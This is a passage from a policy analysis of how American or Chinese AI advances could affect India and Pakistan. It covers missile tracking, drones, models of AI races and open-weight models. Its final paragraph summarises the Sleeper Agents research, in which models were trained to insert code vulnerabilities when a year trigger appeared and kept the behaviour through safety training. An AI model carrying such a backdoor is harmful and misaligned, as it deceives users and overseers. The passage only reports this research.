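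If Pakistan set a compute target soon after India raised its own, or cited India's AI chips when asking China for some, that would be good evidence that it was reacting to India. Neither has visibly happened. A reaction is more likely in military AI, since Pakistan's civilian ministries have shown no sign of comparing their GPU capacity with India's.

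## How one power's AI advance could affect the others

An American or Chinese advance in AI could affect India and Pakistan in at least four ways. It could make nuclear weapons easier to find, improve drones and battlefield intelligence, tempt rivals to rush their own AI, or give other states a better tool if the developer publishes the model. Better tracking of nuclear weapons would affect India and Pakistan much as the nuclear chain does. Publishing a model would have nearly the opposite effect, because it helps the states that receive it.

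### Finding hidden missiles

States put missiles on trucks and submarines so that an attacker cannot find them all. According to a policy brief from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN, 2026), AI could weaken this protection by combining intelligence from many sources to locate the weapons and by making strikes on them more effective. The side that felt threatened might then keep its weapons on high alert.

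Chinese experts have worried for years about how AI could affect nuclear deterrence. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued AI could destabilise deterrence merely by making retaliation less credible. The report said a defender could respond by attacking the enemy's sensors, fooling its algorithms or hiding its own weapons better. It appeared 19 months before China began digging its new missile silos, but it is weak evidence of why Xi approved them, since the silos surprised many Chinese experts.

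A state can also respond by adding weapons, as FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) points out. Suppose China disperses 100 launchers and the United States has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. About ten survive. If the chance rises to 99%, only one survives on average, and China would need 1,000 launchers to expect ten survivors. Yet the United States would still have only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. Tracking could therefore alarm China long before an American president could rely on it. (The calculation treats each launcher separately. In practice, one good disguise might save many of them at once.)

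Extra Chinese missiles aimed at the United States would not necessarily lead India to expand its own arsenal. India would have a stronger reason to add warheads or submarines if China copied American tracking technology and used it to look for Indian launchers. That buildup would alarm Pakistan. An American advance in tracking might therefore affect India and Pakistan mainly through China copying it.

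There is little public evidence that this has begun. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems mostly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring rather than targeting or launch decisions. Even if they are right, an intelligence agency outside nuclear command could be using AI to search for launchers. India's official documents offer few clues. Saalman found that a 2022 report on military AI from its Department of Defence Production did not contain the word "nuclear".

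### Why tracking is difficult

In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) doubt that satellites can reliably follow mobile missiles. Cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have about 30% of the time over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, but watching a whole country takes many satellites. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites, costing $33–46 billion to design and build, could image a given area at most 40% of the time.

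Small radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, but each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that a large one can. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, compared with about $1 billion for an additional large satellite. So the cost of covering a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite.

Software then has to pick out the launchers. If there are a million other vehicles for each launcher and the software mistakes only 0.01% of them for launchers, it produces 100 false targets for every real one. In an experiment reported in 2021, a US Air Force program was right 25% of the time under unfamiliar conditions but reported 90% success. Image recognition has improved much since then, so that result is weak evidence about today's systems. Disguise is a more lasting problem. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that looked exactly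 like an ordinary articulated lorry, and no algorithm can tell the two apart from images in which they look identical.

Israel had more success against mobile missiles in 2025. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes how Israel destroyed Iranian launchers and storage sites. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the next waves. However, Israel could fly aircraft over Iran, and no attacker could count on doing that over China.

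Submarines are harder to find. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves on the surface. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, says that defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick's view that missile submarines will remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

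Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks such forecasts underestimate how much AI could reduce costs. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. OpenAI has raised the possibility of a century's worth of progress in military science every decade, which would make any 20-year forecast unreliable.

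Pimpale's argument also suggests where this channel could fail. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The weaker state can afford to add missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, adding missiles becomes a losing strategy, and the state may turn to sabotage, higher alert or negotiation. A large AI lead could therefore produce a smaller nuclear buildup than a modest lead would, but a more dangerous crisis.

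### Drones and intelligence after May 2025

India and Pakistan both used drones in the May 2025 conflict. In July 2025 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said Pakistan had sent unarmed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. He said they had done no damage. But he also said India needed its own drones and defences because an enemy could learn the weaknesses of foreign ones. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni later said the army had used AI during the conflict to combine intelligence and assess threats.

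In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, stressed the danger of military AI at the UN Security Council, saying that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. He wanted to ban military AI that operates without meaningful human control. A weaker military power has an obvious interest in such a ban, but that does not make the danger less real.

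In June 2025 India's defence ministry announced 13 emergency contracts worth 19.8 billion rupees (about $230 million). They covered drones, loitering munitions, anti-drone systems and light radars, as well as helmets and rifle sights. The ministry said the purchases were for counter-terrorism. Pakistan raised its defence budget by 20% that month, but its best-documented response to the conflict is still its conventional rocket force.

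These purchases are poor evidence of an AI race. Many drones contain little AI and follow a programmed route or an operator's commands. And India had begun much of this work earlier. Saalman lists an AI-based anti-drone system that an Indian company unveiled in 2023 and describes long-running government work on robotic vehicles and combat drones.

China's role in the conflict may matter more for the chain. South Asian Voices (2026) cites reports that China gave Pakistan on-site technical support and live data on Indian forces. If China's AI gets better at analysing satellite images, Pakistan could benefit without buying any AI of its own, and India would have reason to hide its forces better or launch more satellites. As with Chinese arms sales, the effect would reach Pakistan directly from China. This channel could fail if Beijing decided that sharing its best intelligence would reveal too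 much about its collection methods.

### Racing for a lead

States might also compete to build the most powerful AI. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability drawn at random and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster.

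A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. A rival's safe win is therefore as bad as a disaster when e = 1 and as good as the team's own safe win when e = 0.

Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows even its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount, and winning is worth es more than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

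s = 1 / (ne)

with s never above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader instead chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. The model's equations give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
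| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to neglect safety. Adding teams raises the danger throughout the table. However, when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, a third team slightly reduces the risk, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions and still win.

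In the model, when every team knows every other team's capabilities, the danger depends only on the top two teams. If the United States leads and China is second, India could double its AI budget without affecting the danger unless it caught up with China. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a race to pass from China to India to Pakistan. In the nuclear chain, by contrast, India matters to Pakistan however far India is behind the United States.

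The results depend on a single winner taking nearly everything and safety work slowing teams down. If several states could share the benefits of AI, e would be low and the race much safer. If safety work also made AI more useful, a team might have no reason to skip it.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) studies a leader and a laggard that can each cut corners on safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is always safe, and that the laggard has a 10% chance of winning if it is careful and 40% if it accepts a 50% risk that its win causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the laggard and a disaster 0. At e = 1, losing to the leader is also worth 0, so care is worth 0.1 and the gamble 0.2, and the laggard gambles. At e = 0.2, losing is worth 0.8, so care is worth 0.82 and the gamble 0.68, and the laggard is careful. Better relations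 could make the laggard more careful even if it remained just as far behind.

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues model a simpler choice between being safe and being unsafe. Unsafe developers work faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Suppose they work 1.5 times as fast, which makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much per year, and developers that finish together share the prize. If the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, developers do better when all of them are safe than when all are unsafe. But one developer can still gain by being unsafe while the others are safe, unless the risk exceeds 67%.

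With four developers and the same payoffs, the second threshold rises to 83%, because a single unsafe developer can take the whole prize instead of a quarter of it. This assumes that a disaster ruins only the unsafe developer and that the safe ones still get nothing. If a safe developer could win after an unsafe one failed, developers would have much more reason to be safe.

### Open-weight models

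China's AI companies often publish their models' weights, so developers in India can adapt the models and run them on their own computers. These models are close to the best on the market. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index and found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December 2026. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, Chinese releases put India 84 days ahead of where American open-weight models alone would.

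Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Raschka's comparison also leaves out the stronger models that laboratories keep private.

Open-weight models could give India a negative response ratio. Suppose that for every 100 units of AI China adds and publishes, India spends 20 fewer units on its own, a ratio of −0.2. If an American advance leads China to add 50 units, India then spends 10 fewer. If Pakistan responds to Indian spending with a ratio of 0.8, it spends 8 fewer. The American advance would still affect Pakistan, but it would reduce Pakistani spending.

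Pakistan might instead respond to the increase in India's AI capabilities. But Pakistan can download the same model, so India gains no obvious advantage over it. India would still benefit more than Pakistan if it had better engineers and more chips to run the model.

The effect on spending could also be the opposite. DeepSeek's R1 made building an Indian model look affordable, and Sarvam trains its own models while selling access to Chinese ones. Open-weight releases clearly improve what India can do, but nobody has shown whether India spends less as a result.

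The main objection is that India would become dependent on a rival. China cannot take back weights that Indian companies have already downloaded, but its companies could stop publishing new ones, and old models soon lose much of their value. India would then need enough engineers and computing capacity to continue by itself, which it might not have if cheap Chinese models had driven Indian developers out of business.

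A downloaded model could also contain hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Running a Chinese model on Indian servers would not protect against a trigger like this. The risk seems acceptable for translation or customer service, where a failure would do limited harm. The Indian armed forces have much more reason to pay for models of their own, and that spending could alarm Pakistan in the usual way.
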